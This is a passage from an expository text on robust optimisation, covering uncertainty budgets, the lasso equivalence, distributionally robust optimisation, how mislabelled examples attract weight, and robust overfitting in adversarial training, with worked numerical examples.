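Suppose there are 100 uncertain coefficients and each can raise the sum by up to 1. Soyster's method requires a reserve of 100. With a budget of 31, the reserve is 31 and the probability of a violation is below 1%. An ellipsoidal set with Ω = 3.1 gives the same reserve here.

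The saving depends on the coefficients' errors being independent. If one miscalibrated instrument shifts all 100 coefficients by a third of their permitted error, this systematic error does not average out, so the sum rises by 33 and the constraint fails.

Outside linear programming, the exact worst case can take too long to compute. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe approximations that may reject a safe design but do not accept an unsafe one. For quadratic constraints whose uncertain quantities each vary within a fixed range, the approximation never rejects a design that could withstand errors π/2 times as large as those specified.

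### When robustness is the same as a penalty

In 2008 Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor showed that some robust problems are identical to familiar forms of regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty for large coefficients. Suppose a linear formula with weights *w* predicts the targets *y* from a table of readings *X*. Let ‖·‖ be the length of a list of numbers, the square root of its sum of squares. If the readings in column *i* can contain errors of total length *c*ᵢ, then

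worst-case ‖*y* − (*X* + errors)*w*‖ = ‖*y* − *Xw*‖ + Σ *c*ᵢ|*w*ᵢ|.

Errors in column *i* lengthen the vector of prediction errors by at most *c*ᵢ|*w*ᵢ|, so the worst case cannot exceed the right-hand side. It reaches that value when the errors in every column push the predictions further in the direction they are already wrong. The penalty on the right is the one used in the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

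Suppose the agronomist has rainfall and 999 useless inputs for her 100 fields, and guards against errors as large as 35% of each column's length. An input then gets a non-zero weight only if its correlation with the remaining prediction errors exceeds 0.35. The largest chance correlation among the 999 useless inputs is typically about 0.33, so the formula usually excludes them all. Rainfall keeps about 81% of its proper weight, and the error on new fields is about 1.15, compared with 4.7 for the formula that fitted every yield exactly.

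Penalising weights helps because a weight that only fits noise rarely improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. Like shrinkage, the penalty also weakens real effects.

The penalty depends on the set of errors allowed. If all the columns share one error budget *c*, the penalty becomes *c* × ‖*w*‖. Spreading the weight equally across ten gauges that record the same rainfall cuts this penalty to 32% of its value when one gauge has all the weight. Spreading the weight does not change the lasso penalty, which applies when every gauge can be wrong at once.

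### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to probabilities. The set contains distributions close to the one in the data, and the designer minimises the worst average loss over all of them. This limits the harm from any distribution shift that stays within the set.

The forester who expected sparks to be 1,000 times as frequent in one half of the forest as in the other could allow for up to 10% of sparks falling anywhere. In the worst case, all of those land in the safe half, where the patches are largest. With the same total area of firebreaks, the best design against this case has patches that each cover 0.18% of the forest in the risky half and 0.78% in the safe half.

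| Design | Expected loss, usual sparks | Expected loss, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the usual sparks | 0.11% | 5.1% |
| Robust to 10% of sparks falling anywhere | 0.18% | 0.48% |
| Robust to any pattern (equal patches) | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The middle design cuts the loss from evenly spread sparks by nine tenths, although that pattern lies far outside the set it was optimised for. Its losses in an ordinary year are much smaller than those of equal patches.

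*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to image classifiers that face a different mix of classes in use than in training. A car's camera, for instance, records more pedestrians in some parts of a city than in others. A standard network had an average error of about 24% on ImageNet but about 80% on some classes, so its overall error would rise sharply wherever those classes were common.

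Preparing for the single worst class can be too pessimistic, so the researchers considered only class mixes within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training mix. Their algorithm alternates between increasing the weight of high-loss classes and training the network with those weights. They report significant improvements over other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 when the class mix changed adversarially.

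The method assumes that images within each class look the same as they did in training. If it only reweights existing examples, it cannot prepare a network for kinds of images missing from the training data. For example, if the training data contain no cows on beaches, extra weight on cows in pastures does not help the model recognise a cow on a beach, and the model could still rely on grass as a spurious feature.

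### How wrong labels attract the weight

Distributionally robust optimisation gives extra weight to examples with a high loss. These may be rare cases that the model needs to learn, but they may also have wrong labels.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for one common set. Suppose the adversary multiplies the weight of each example by 1 + *h*, where *h* averages zero and its square averages at most ρ. The average loss then rises by the average of *h* × loss. This is largest when *h* is proportional to how far the loss lies above its mean, so the worst-case weight is

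1 + √ρ × (loss − mean loss) / standard deviation of loss,

provided that no weight is negative.

Suppose a model has learned a task correctly, but 50 of its 1,000 training examples are mislabelled. If its loss is 0.1 on each correctly labelled example and 4 on each mislabelled one, the mean loss is 0.295 and the standard deviation is 0.85. With ρ = 1, each mislabelled example gets a weight of 5.4, so together they make up 27% of the total weight instead of 5%. A stricter method that trained only on the 5% of examples with the highest loss would train entirely on wrong labels.

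The weights would be the same if the 50 examples were correctly labelled cows on beaches, each with a loss of 4. The losses alone are not enough to determine which situation applies.

Information about groups helps robust optimisation avoid favouring wrong labels. If 5% of labels are wrong in every class, weighting whole classes does not favour the wrong labels. But if most of the errors fall in one class, that class will probably have the highest loss and receive extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues' remedy for spurious features also required knowing each example's group.

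Another fix is to ignore the examples with the highest losses before looking for the worst case. Runtian Zhai and others proposed this in 2021, after identifying outliers as a cause of the method's unstable results. In the example, ignoring the worst 5% removes all the wrong labels. If the data also contained 50 cows on beaches, the same cutoff would remove whichever group the model fitted worse. The user therefore has to guess how much of the data is bad, and a user who guesses too high discards the rare cases that the method was meant to protect.

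Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise*, proved that an efficient algorithm can handle both problems at once in a very simple model. The model has one artificial neuron, which applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. The labels can be arbitrary, and the data can shift within a limited distance. With high probability, the error of the learned neuron under the worst-case distribution is at most

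*C* × OPT + ε,

where OPT is the error of the best robust neuron under that distribution, *C* is a constant that does not depend on the number of inputs, and ε shrinks as the data grow.

This is a considerable achievement because, even without distribution shift, the problem is computationally intractable unless the data meet certain conditions. But if the worst-case weights concentrate on mislabelled points, the benchmark, OPT, is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also does not extend to networks with many neurons.

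### Overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training is robust optimisation with a separate set for each input, made up of every altered version the adversary could make. The altered inputs keep their original labels. In 2020 Leslie Rice and others reported that after a certain amount of this training, the error on attacked test images starts to rise, an effect they called robust overfitting. In ordinary training on the same images, test error often doesn't rise in this way.

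In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that adversarial attacks create label noise. An attacked image may be more ambiguous than the original, but it is still given the original label with full certainty. If only 90% of natural images like the altered one are cats, labelling all the altered ones "cat" is equivalent to getting at least 10% of the labels wrong.

The stable input from the two-input classifier shows how this depends on the size of the attack. When its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 1 almost always means the target is +1. If an adversary lowers that reading by 0.5, 98% of natural examples with the resulting reading are still +1. The figure is 83% after a push of 0.8 and 17% after a push of 1.2. Training still labels the example +1 in all three cases.

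To test the idea, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs once and kept the altered versions fixed. Ordinary training on these images produced clear overfitting when the alterations were large. Training on the unaltered images did not, nor did training on images with Gaussian noise strong enough to cause a similar test error. Robust overfitting was also weaker when the attacks were smaller or the images were easier to classify, as their theory predicts.

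Network size also mattered. In long training runs, a small network's error on attacked images kept falling, a medium-sized network's fell and then rose, and a large network's fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 passes through the data. This last pattern, called double descent, also appears in networks trained on wrong labels.

These experiments suggest that something like label noise is involved, but whether a label is noisy depends on what counts as the right answer. If the goal is to recover the label of the original image, the copied label is correct by definition. The proof that attacks create label noise also relies on the strong assumption that the probability of the correct label curves upwards in every direction around each image. Dong and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting is good, but the evidence does not rule out other causes.

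The simplest repair is to stop training when the error on attacked validation images starts to rise. Rice and others found that several standard forms of regularisation worked no better. But stopping early sacrifices some accuracy on either ordinary or attacked images, because the two often peak at different times. Dong and colleagues instead replace the copied labels with probabilities, obtained by blending the original label with the predictions of an adversarially trained network. They report consistent improvements across several models and datasets.

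The 2026 proof that vision transformers can overfit harmlessly under adversarial training does not contradict this result, because it covers only attacks too small to make an image ambiguous.

### What the set leaves out

The guarantee covers only the changes the designer included in the set. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the set. If a bad harvest makes material I 3% weaker than stated, the drug company's profit falls from the guaranteed $8,295 to about $5,880. No set of possible strengths would protect the company against a ban on the drug.

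Defenders of robust optimisation can reply that every design relies on some uncertainty set, and that the ordinary optimum relies on the smallest possible one. Stating the set at least lets other people check it. A supplier who reads that material I varies by at most 0.5% can say that it sometimes varies by 3%, whereas a plan based only on the average strength gives the supplier no reason to mention this.

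A common alternative is to assign probabilities to the possible conditions and allow a small chance of failure. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that this approach is less cautious when the probabilities are known, as they roughly are for a call centre that handles thousands of calls a day. But they argue that people seldom know the full distribution when many quantities are uncertain, and that estimating it could take an unrealistic amount of data. They also doubt that a small chance of failure means much to someone who depends on a single pension fund.

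A robust design sometimes protects against errors outside the set it was designed for. The robust antenna designs allowed for errors of 0.1% but still worked with errors of 2%. In the forest designed for 10% of stray sparks, a tree growing in a firebreak can join two patches of 0.78%, so one spark burns at most about 1.6% of the forest. In the original design it could burn 20%. The forester planned only for stray sparks, but smaller patches also limit the damage from stray trees. Designers cannot count on this extra protection, but they can plan for larger changes with the "globalized" robust problem. It allows a constraint to fail outside the set, but only by an amount proportional to the distance from it. *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization* describes this as controlled deterioration.

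Enlarging the set is simpler, but can cost more than it saves. If the drug company guarded against a 3% drop in the strength of material I, material II would again be the better choice, with a guaranteed profit of $6,906. The company would give up $1,389 in a normal year to gain about $1,025 in a year with a bad harvest. That would raise its average profit only if harvests were bad more than half the time.
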